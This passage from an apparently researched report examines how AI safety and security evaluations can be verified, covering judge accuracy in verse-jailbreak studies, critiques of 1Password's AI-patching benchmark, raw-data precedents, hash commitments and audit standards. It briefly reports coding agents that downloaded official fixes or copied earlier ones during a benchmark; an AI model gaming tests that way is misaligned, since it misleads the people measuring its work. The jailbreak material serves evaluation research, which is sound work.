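A reader can use the four counts to calculate a sensitivity of 183/186, or 98%, and a specificity of 271/314, or 86%. Summary rates can't replace the counts because papers define them differently. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, which is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 answers. The correction formula needs false alarms as a share of the safe answers, which is about 13%.

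An automated judge and human labellers can produce similar totals while disagreeing on many individual answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people labelled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and the judge labelled 150, and calls the two closely consistent. With those totals, the judge and the people could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 answers.

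A paper should also report an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, both between the judge and human raters and among the raters, because raw agreement can be high even when the judge is useless. In a second set of 900 answers that Bin Safi tested, most were refusals, so one small model agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time without labelling any answer compliant. Its kappa was only 0.45, compared with 0.81 for the matrix from *SARSteer*.

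Neither figure means much unless the authors explain how they chose the answers that people labelled. A random sample shows how the judge performs on typical answers, but a sample of answers the judge flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, can reveal false alarms and not missed harm. A study that compares two kinds of prompt needs a separate confusion matrix for each, because the judge may be less accurate on one kind.

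The number of labels needn't be large. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 human labels are enough to narrow the confidence interval for the true rate to ten percentage points. DEXAI already has human labels for three times as many answers. Two confusion matrices, one for plain prompts and one for verse, would contain eight numbers and no dangerous text.

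## What access to raw data has exposed

In August 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, a new research unit at the password manager company 1Password, reported how often its automated judges agreed with human reviewers, the kind of figure that DEXAI left out. It also released the material the judges had assessed. Within six weeks, critics were using the paper and the data to attack the study's main results.

### How 1Password tested AI-written patches

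A patch is a change to a program's code meant to close a security hole. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write patches for six recently disclosed holes in open-source software, including one in Linux known as Copy Fail. They chose difficult cases, in which the official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

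Each model wrote 540 patches for each security hole, 20 for every combination of three working set-ups and nine prompts. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the hole or how to fix it. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 total patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

The same two models then judged their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the two sets of verdicts. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes, which removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new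 one, or both.

The home page of 1Password's lab, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, has the slogan "Data or it didn't happen". SecurityBrief UK reported at the launch that 1Password was releasing the patches, the dataset and the software used to generate and check them. The release includes the 400 excluded patches, so outsiders can also check the exclusions.

### Errors that the authors had already written down

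Davi Ottenheimer published one of the main critiques, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), on his security blog, flyingpenguin. The title makes an accusation about motive, and part of the post concerns an executive's unrelated opinions. The post's points about the figures are more useful because Ottenheimer cites the section of the paper behind each one.

The automated verdicts matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. If that rate held for all the patches, the true share of clean fixes could be anywhere from 0% to about 60%, depending on which way the judges erred. Ottenheimer concludes that the judges were wrong one time in three, which may be too harsh. Mierczuk and colleagues say they used disagreements between the two models to choose cases for human review. If the 65.9% comes mainly from those cases, the judges probably did better on ordinary patches. The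 judges and the human reviewers may also have sometimes disagreed only about the kind of failure, which wouldn't affect the 26.0% share of clean fixes.

The Copy Fail patches provide firmer evidence. The researchers had told the judges to treat the official fix as correct, but the judges had only the original version, which contained a small error that the Linux maintainers corrected in a follow-up change. Mierczuk and colleagues compared the patches with the corrected code, without using the judges, and found the error in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches. The judges had caught 24 of these 248 cases.

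The study reported that 4.5% of patches, or about 274 of the 6,080, introduced a new vulnerability. Adding the 224 that the judges missed would raise that rate to about 8%. If the judges had marked all 224 as clean fixes, removing them would lower the clean-fix rate from 26.0% to about 22%. The reported rate of new vulnerabilities was therefore badly wrong, but this error alone affects the main result much less.

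A similar problem occurred with a security flaw in Google's Chrome browser. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the judges marked many of those patches as clean.

The researchers found both problems themselves and described them in the paper, but left the headline rates unchanged. Ottenheimer also says the abstract repeats the 26.0%, which appears to be a mistake, since the abstract published under the original title contains no percentages. The company's announcement did use the figure, and according to Ottenheimer it left out both the 65.9% and the missed kernel errors. Its readers had no reason to suspect that the researchers doubted part of their own scoring.

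### One set of patches, four success rates

On 15 September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a critique, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its main objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and the study used only the models' default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack program supplied with the task.

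Trail of Bits itself says that 86% is far too generous as a success rate, because a patch can block one attack and leave the hole open to others. But the figure shows how much the success rate depends on how success is defined. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a 47% success rate, which it described as the share of patches that fixed the hole without causing new problems. That is close to the sum of 1Password's first two groups, 46.1%, but the patches in the second group did cause new problems.

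| What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The patch blocks the supplied attack | 86% (of 3,067 patches) |
| It closes the hole and adds no new one, but may change other behaviour | 46.1% |
| It closes the hole and leaves other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| It does all that in a robust way | 17% |

The last figure comes from the lab's home page. Many patches that passed the judges blocked only one way to reach the flaw, so 1Password also counted how many were robust.

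The errors that Ottenheimer highlights mean that the models' patches were worse than 1Password reported, while Trail of Bits' objections suggest that the models could have done better under fairer conditions. Both critiques can be right, since Ottenheimer's is about how the patches were scored and Trail of Bits' is about how the test was set up.

It is unclear how much the misleading prompts mattered. 1Password reports that the models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when they had only correct information and 15% when they had wrong information about the cause or the fix. On those figures, removing every misleading prompt would raise the headline rate by only five points. Ottenheimer cites a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% may include patches with side effects or cover a narrower set of prompts. Anyone can settle the question by sorting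 the released patches by prompt.

Other studies support 1Password's general finding that AI-written patches often fail, though not its percentage. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University tested AI coding agents on 112 real bugs. The newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the software maintainers' own tests only about 61% of the time. On PatchBench, another benchmark Wheeler describes, the best score was 59%, and every agent failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks. The 61% and 59% results are much higher than 1Password's 26%, but 1Password had picked unusually complex holes and put wrong information in some of its prompts.

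1Password also didn't measure how often human programmers succeed in fixing the same six security holes. Ottenheimer points out that in the two cases readers can check from the paper, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases are too few to establish a rate for humans, but they make it harder to tell whether 26% is bad.

### What Hussain asked of industry research

Suha Sabi Hussain, a security researcher, read the paper when it came out, discussed it with colleagues and dismissed it. Hussain (2026) explains in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, a blog post of 22 September, that she returned to it because 1Password's publicity had brought the results into news coverage and companies' security plans. After Hussain first criticised the paper on social media, other researchers wrote to say that they had noticed the same problems but had nowhere to raise them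 or feared a backlash.

Many of Hussain's objections required no data. One diagram's caption refers to asterisks that the diagram doesn't contain, and the arithmetic has mistakes. The authors claim that very little earlier work exists and cite 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. Hussain names AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI-written security fixes, as an obvious omission. Meta (2025) had released it more than a year earlier, with a description of previous work by Google, so the claim about earlier work was easy to check.

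Hussain also objects that the paper uses "peer review" to describe comments from three people in the industry whom the authors thank. Colleagues' comments can improve a paper a great deal, but colleagues can't stop its publication. A reader who sees "peer review" on a company's paper will probably assume that an editor chose the reviewers.

Hussain asked for a correction or a retraction, and argued that a critic who shows that a claim is false doesn't have to supply the right answer. That argument is fair, because showing that a judge missed 224 known errors undermines the reported rate even if the critic doesn't know the true one.

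The critics also had interests at stake. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the firm's partnership with OpenAI in a programme to find and fix holes in open-source software, and Mierczuk and colleagues had used two patches from that programme as a case study. According to Hussain, all three authors had last worked at Trail of Bits, and Hussain had also worked there at some point. These connections are a reason to check the firm's claims with care, and anyone who doubts the figure of 2,634 can run the attack program against the released patches.

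### How 1Password replied

1Password's post about the study now refers to updates made on 26 October 2026. 1Password welcomes criticism there and accepts that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It defends them as a model of what developers might plausibly face, including cost limits and wrong information, and proposes testing whether stronger checks would improve the results.

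The post's title now specifies "complex, novel vulnerabilities", which addresses Ottenheimer's complaint that it omitted "complex". The three headline percentages are unchanged, and the post doesn't mention the 65.9% agreement, the kernel errors the judges missed or the use of the tested models as judges. The revised post partly addresses Trail of Bits' criticism but barely addresses Ottenheimer's.

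The paper and the post also describe the researchers' original prediction differently. In the paper, they expected the models to fail or introduce new holes more than 30% of the time, but in the post, they expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. Both can be true only if they expected a failure rate between 30% and 33%, which would be an unusually precise prediction.

The criticism didn't reach everyone. Publishing data lets experts find errors, but it does little for a reader who sees only the headline. In mid-October, Bressers (2026) opened *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, a podcast with one of the authors, by praising the paper's "very scientific approach". On 2 December, Yamashita (2026) covered the study in the Japanese outlet ITmedia under a headline that described three in four AI patches as defective.

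### Mistakes that turned up in other tests

The Northwestern researchers found some of the problems with their own test by examining what the AI agents had done during it. Pogorelec reports that one agent, which had access to the web, downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier related fix almost line for line. A third found a configuration file that pointed to the answer. The patches alone might have looked like excellent work, so a firm that published only success rates would have hidden the problem from its readers, perhaps unknowingly.

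The records also showed failures that were not the models' fault. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark marked it as wrong because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. Adding instructions on how to build and test the code raised the agents' success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

Even a careful check of the scoring can miss an error. *CVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 20 security fixes, used tests written by a language model to decide whether a patch worked. The developer confirmed that each test failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the officially fixed code. Five of the tests rejected other, equally valid fixes, which this check could not detect. A correction in May 2026 raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between models became statistically significant.

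Large companies' benchmarks have similar faults. EVMBench, an open benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests AI on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed it and reported disputed and invalid entries in the kind of public data used for such tests, and a risk that models had already seen the answers. OpenZeppelin sells smart contract audits, so it may gain from doubts about automated rivals. But it credited the two companies with releasing the benchmark, which made its review possible.

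### What happened when medical journals asked for the data

These examples don't show how often raw data reveal serious problems, because people write about the datasets in which they find problems. Better evidence comes from biomedicine, where journals and researchers have asked many authors at once for their data.

*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes Miyakawa's work as an editor of the neuroscience journal *Molecular Brain*. Miyakawa handled about 180 manuscripts from 2017 to 2019 and returned 41 of them before review with a request for raw data. Authors withdrew 21 of the 41. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the remaining 20 because the data provided were insufficient, so only one passed.

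Miyakawa suspects that in some cases the data never existed, which is possible, but authors who withdraw a paper may just prefer a journal that asks for less work. Miyakawa also chose the 41 manuscripts by editorial judgement, so the result doesn't mean that 40 in every 41 biomedical papers lack proper data. It does show that a manuscript can look complete when its authors can't or won't support it with raw data.

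John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, looked for false data in 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020 (Carlisle, 2021, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). For 153 trials he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and for the other 373 he had only the manuscript with its summary tables.

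| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | Trials with false data | Trials he judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with individual patients | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The spreadsheets let Carlisle see signs of fabrication that averages hide, such as blocks of figures copied from one group of patients to another. But they account for only part of the gap between 44% and 2%. For part of the period, the journal asked for spreadsheets when a trial already looked suspicious, so the 153 trials with spreadsheets probably included more bad ones. Carlisle also made all the judgements alone, knowing which trials had come with a spreadsheet. Still, the 67 trials make up 13% of everything submitted, and he would probably have missed most of them with only the summary tables.

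Authors often say that their data are available on request. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) tested this by emailing requests for the data behind 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had indicated that they would share them. Only 14% replied, and about 7% supplied the data. Some of the others may have had good reasons to refuse, such as patients who had not agreed to sharing, but then they should not have offered the data.

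### What carries over to AI testing

The result about requests is the most directly relevant, because DEXAI's stories paper also offers data on request, at the lab's discretion. Nobody seems to have reported how the lab handles such requests, and it may answer every one promptly. Still, the biomedical evidence suggests giving such an offer very little credit until someone has used it, and DEXAI's offer is weaker than those in the biomedical study, where researchers had not reserved the right to refuse.

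Miyakawa's results depended on his power as an editor to refuse publication. A testing firm faces no such check when it posts a preprint to arXiv, which doesn't ask for raw data, or publishes on its own website.

Carlisle's 44% shouldn't be applied to AI red-teaming. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so inventing patients saves a dishonest researcher years of work. Querying a chatbot is cheap by comparison. 1Password reports average costs of $2.11 and $2.81 per attempt to write and validate a patch, or about $16,000 for all 6,480 attempts, and a chatbot's answer to a poem costs far less. A firm that wants an alarming result has little need to fake one, because it can pick prompts that work or use a judge that raises many false alarms. The faults to expect are therefore biased selection, wrong labels and missing answers.

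Raw data are also weaker evidence against fabrication in AI testing than in medical research. Invented records for hundreds of patients tend to contain patterns that a statistician can spot, but someone who wants 500 convincing chatbot answers can ask a chatbot to write them. The saved answers don't prove which model wrote them or when.

But AI safety data are better than trial data for checking judgements. A researcher who re-analyses a trial can't go back and examine the patients, whereas an AI model's answer is a complete record of everything the judge had to assess. Outsiders can label DEXAI's answers again with stricter criteria or different judges. If the answer is a software patch, they can also run the code. If labelling errors are more common than fraud in this field, access to the answers may be more useful to readers than Carlisle's spreadsheets were.

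### Whether openness is penalised

A reader who counted known errors would now rank 1Password's study below DEXAI's poetry paper. 1Password published an agreement rate of 65.9%, and critics quoted it against the company. DEXAI reported only "strong agreement", so critics had no figure to quote, though the true rate could be higher or lower than 65.9%. 1Password also described the errors its judges had missed, which supplied much of Ottenheimer's critique. Other firms could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

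Closed papers still draw criticism. Critics forced the paper on AI and ransomware offline although its authors had released no dataset, and two journals retracted Surgisphere's studies after the company refused to hand over its data. Schneier and others objected to DEXAI's secrecy within days. But critics of a closed paper can usually say only that evidence is missing or that a source doesn't support a claim, whereas 1Password's critics could name 248 faulty patches.

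Open data also isn't enough to attract scrutiny. Hussain and colleagues ignored the 1Password paper until it became influential, and Trail of Bits had a reason to defend a programme that the paper criticised. An open dataset from an obscure firm might go unread for years. The 1Password case therefore doesn't prove that openness caused the criticism, though openness did make it more precise.

Evaluators can avoid penalising openness by considering how likely an error was to be found. Suppose that three in ten papers contain a serious error, and that outsiders find 80% of such errors when the data are public but only 10% when they are not. If nobody has reported an error in an open paper, the chance that it contains one is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. For a closed paper with no reported errors, the chance is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28%, only slightly below the initial 30%. These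 figures are invented, but the closed paper would still be more likely to contain an error under any assumptions in which public data make errors easier to find.

Readers also learn more from an error in an open paper, because they can see which results it affects. Ottenheimer, a hostile critic of 1Password, accepts the count of 248 because anyone can repeat it. He also accepts the finding that models tend to patch the route shown in the sample attack and miss a parallel route to the same flaw, because it comes from reading the patches. Both results still stand because they don't depend on the judges. If DEXAI's judges were wrong a third of the time, nobody outside the lab could work out which of its results to keep.

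## Proving a result while the material stays private

A firm that can't safely publish its prompts and answers can still let outsiders check parts of its results. It can do this in at least five ways, and it can combine them.

| Substitute for release | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted record-level results | The percentages follow from the labels | Whether the labels are right and the answers exist |
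| Hash commitment | Nobody has changed the file since the firm published its code | Whether the file was complete and honest to begin with |
| Gated access | Whatever approved people find and are free to report | Everything, until somebody uses it |
| Outside audit | Roughly how many labels are wrong | Tests that the firm left out of its records |
| Independent rerun | The prompts still draw unsafe answers | Whether the firm picked its best prompts |

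### Labels without the text

DEXAI could publish a redacted table of the 500 verdicts on its handwritten poems, showing how many of the 310 unsafe labels depended on a two-to-one vote among the judges. The 62% unsafe rate would be more doubtful if 150 of them did than if ten did.

But anyone could make up such a table without querying a model. A firm can make its table harder to fake by adding harmless details, such as the time and length of each answer and the identifier that commercial interfaces usually return with it. The model's developer could then check the rows against its own logs, if it still had them and was willing to help.

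### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment lets a firm fix the contents of a file in public without showing the file to anyone. It takes five steps:

1. The firm puts its prompts, answers, labels and exclusions into one file.
2. It adds a long random value, which it keeps secret.
3. It runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length.
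4. It publishes the code in a place whose date it can't alter, such as the preprint itself.
5. Later it gives the file and the random value to a reviewer, who runs the same function and compares the result with the published code.

In symbols, the code is c = H(r ‖ F), where F is the file, r is the random value, H is the hash function and ‖ means that r is followed by F. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same code, or work back from the code to the file.

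The random value prevents guessing. Without it, if a firm committed only to the number of unsafe answers out of 500, an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 500 and see which code matched.

If the firm publishes a single code for the whole file, a reviewer needs the whole file to check it. To show only some of its records, the firm can instead give each record its own random value and code, publish all 500 codes, and later reveal only the records a reviewer asks for, along with their random values.

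A matching code proves that the file hasn't changed since the firm published the code, but not that the file was complete or that the firm chose its contents honestly. If DEXAI had written 60 poems and put only the best 20 in the file, or filled it with invented answers, the code would still match. A dishonest firm could also publish codes for ten versions of its results and later reveal only the most useful one.

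A firm that commits to its prompts and scoring rules before the test can't quietly drop the prompts that fail. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. But the firm might still have tried the prompts informally before committing to them.

### Anthropic's ledger of 7,349 codes

In 2026, Anthropic used hash commitments on a large scale for security holes that its Claude models found in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each commitment is the SHA-3-512 hash of a file containing the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and other details. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, its public ledger shows only the hash and a date. After the time allowed for repairs, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone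 can check it against the hash. The listed contents don't include a random value to prevent guessing, but nobody could guess a full technical report word for word.

Anthropic never removes a code from the ledger. If it withdraws a finding or discovers that two are the same, it notes this in the entry. A reader can therefore count the commitments that Anthropic never opened.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by then, but the ledger covers only those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Its dates don't prove that a code existed on a given day, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the code. Proof would require a dated copy of the page made by someone else.

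DEXAI's November 2025 preprint could easily have included a code computed from the text of its 20 test poems. Without one, readers will have no way to confirm that any poems DEXAI later releases are the ones it tested.

### Access for approved people

The value of gated access depends on who gets in and what they are free to report. If the firm publishes its criteria for access, a critic it turns away can show that they qualified. If it also publishes how many people applied and how many it refused, readers can see whether it actually grants access.

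This is possible even when the material is dangerous. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list safeguards that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, limits on what each person can open, and supervised reading rooms. Their proposal is about AI developers' secrets, but a reading room would work equally well for 20 poems.

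### What 60 records can reveal

An auditor can check a study's labels without reading all the answers. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the auditor draws 60 records at random. The chance that all 60 have the right label is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

For a file of only 500 records, the chance is slightly higher, about 96%, because the auditor never draws the same record twice. Detecting rarer errors takes a larger sample.

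| Share of labels that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 60 records | Chance of finding an error in 300 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

An auditor who finds no errors in 60 records can reasonably conclude that at most about 5% of the labels are wrong. For DEXAI's handwritten poems, that would be 25 labels out of 500. Even if all 25 were harmless answers labelled unsafe, the unsafe rate would fall only from 62% to 57%. An auditor who mainly suspected exaggeration could draw all 60 records from the 310 answers labelled unsafe and, on finding no errors, conclude that the true rate is at least about 59%.

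The same sample would be far too small to check the 8.08% rate on plain prompts, because a 5% error rate could account for more than half of it. One error does not discredit a study. An auditor who found six wrong labels in 60 could report an error rate of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 20%.

The auditor must draw the sample. If DEXAI had 25 wrong labels and chose the records itself, it could take all 60 from the 475 correct ones, and the auditor would find no errors. The firm should also publish a code for each record before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't correct labels once it knows which ones the auditor will read.

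Anthropic's flaw-finding programme shows why it matters how findings are selected for outside review. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. These were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. The 94.2% rate may not hold for another 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent straight to the software's maintainers without that check.

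A random sample can't reveal tests that are missing from the list. To find those, an auditor could check the firm's bills. If a study needed 60,000 answers and the firm was billed for 90,000 requests, the auditor can ask about the other 30,000, which may be failed connections or another project. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check on AI developers, in which auditors compare a company's use of computing power with the systems it has disclosed. They think auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields.

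### Running the tests again somewhere else

DEXAI could also give its poems to a university under a confidentiality agreement. The university would send them to the models from its own accounts and label the answers itself. DEXAI couldn't have invented those answers, and the university wouldn't depend on DEXAI's judges. The test would need only 500 requests.

The models may have changed since November 2025, and Charnock and colleagues stress that replicating an evaluation requires continued access to the same version of the model. Except for downloadable models, the developer would have to keep the old version available. A rerun also uses the firm's own choice of poems. The university could test that choice by supplying 20 harmful requests of its own and asking DEXAI to turn all of them into verse.

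The problem is harder when neither side can show its material to the other, as when a testing firm wants to protect its prompts and a developer wants to protect an unreleased model. They can use a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that hides programs and data even from the machine's owner. Both sides agree on a program and load their encrypted material into the enclave, which releases only the agreed output, such as a count of unsafe answers. The enclave can also produce a signed record of which program ran.

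This technology has had only small trials. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, current systems need everyone to be online at once and handle large computations inefficiently. Even a perfect enclave would prove only that the agreed program produced the number. If that program included a judge that raised many false alarms, the number would include them.

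### A discovery that only governments have confirmed

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. Secrecy is easy to justify here because the details could help attackers, few people could work them out alone, and organisations need time to move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect.

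Readers have evidence beyond the companies' own claims. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

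Whitehouse's statement works as an attestation, in which an outside body vouches for material the public can't see. It is good evidence that the weakness is real, because the NCSC has the expertise to judge and would damage its reputation by being wrong, but it conveys little else. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the US National Security Agency. The link to the two companies comes from their own statement that the US announcement referred to their findings.

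The American and British statements may not be independent either. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't report whether the NCSC repeated the work. The NCSC also has an interest in the result because it wants organisations to replace old cryptography, and Whitehouse cited the discovery as proof that the agency's deadlines aren't optional. This calls for some care, but it is hardly a reason to think the NCSC would vouch for a false result.

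The companies' behaviour is further evidence that the discovery is real. They had planned to replace their own cryptography in several years' time, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to take on that much work if they doubted the discovery.

Publication settles such questions more precisely. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours about a different result, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. When Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, outside cryptographers could see that the new attack posed no immediate threat, because it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme,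 and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Sometimes researchers can prove that they have an attack without explaining it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The researchers could even keep the code private and prove that the attack works by recovering the secret part of a new key made by an outsider. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert often has to confirm that the theorem matches the claimed result.

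Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose which kind of result they have, and a demonstration would reveal which algorithm was weak. Their announcement doesn't include a hash commitment, which could have let them prove later what they knew in December without revealing it now.

Few testing firms could obtain an attestation like the NCSC's. The agency was involved because the discovery concerned national security, and it had a secure channel for the details. The UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart might consider a firm's evidence that a chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but no government is likely to vouch for the labels on DEXAI's 20 poems.

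Brundage and colleagues describe a modest precedent in which METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document so that it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A university department or a non-profit evaluator might read DEXAI's 500 answers in the same way. Its public statement would need more detail than the word "valid". For example, "We drew 60 answers at random and disagreed with three labels" would let readers estimate the rate of disagreement across all 500.

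### How much assurance an audit gives

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. Each level indicates how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment |
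| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view of the model's inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new tricks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

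The last entry in the table looks less theoretical since the announcement of 5 December.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

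A small testing firm couldn't pay such sums, but it wouldn't need to, because those audits cover a developer's systems and practices, while an audit of the poetry study would cover 500 answers. The difference between the two lower levels still applies. An auditor who interviewed DEXAI's researchers and accepted their account would be roughly at AAL-1. One who drew a random sample and reran some of the tests would be closer to AAL-2, the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch cherry-picking.

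Also in January, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators. At AL1, evaluators can query a model and receive minimal information about it. At AL2, they can see some of its inner workings and receive substantial information, and at AL3 they get full access to both. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the three standards the Code mentions. Limited time is also part of the problem. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with one Claude model.

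These access levels describe what a developer shows an evaluator. DEXAI tested released models through their ordinary interfaces, which is less access than AL1. More access wouldn't make its papers easier to check, because readers need to see DEXAI's own records, and no access level covers those.

### Standards for evaluators

The most specific current standard is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the standard. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

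In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories that sets out further conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum asks that AI companies not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that the evaluators keep full editorial control. A security vendor that sold filters to a developer on a large scale would not meet these conditions.

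Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the AI company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are about to join. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the correct checklist answer was still "No". Readers could learn of the talks from METR's own published disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties as well. *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites, asks about the previous 48 months.

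Another gap in AEF-1 concerns assessors partly owned by a developer's competitors. OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement.

Most of these rules guard against evaluators who are too close to the developer, which is the more important limit for a firm like DEXAI. As far as outsiders know, no developer controlled or paid for the poetry study, so it would pass. But DEXAI has an interest in an alarming result. Only the general duty to disclose conflicts would cover that interest, and the three preprints contain no such disclosure.

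Official guidance is less specific. The international network's July 2026 guide, which UK AISI describes as the network's first best-practice document, excludes red-teaming. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for others to replicate the work where feasible. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report of an EU AI Office workshop on what qualifications and independence to require of outside evaluators.

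### Who pays the auditor

The organisation under audit usually pays the auditor, who therefore has the same reason to be lenient as a firm that tests a laboratory's model under contract. Brundage and colleagues compare this danger to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients led some auditors to approve whatever they received.

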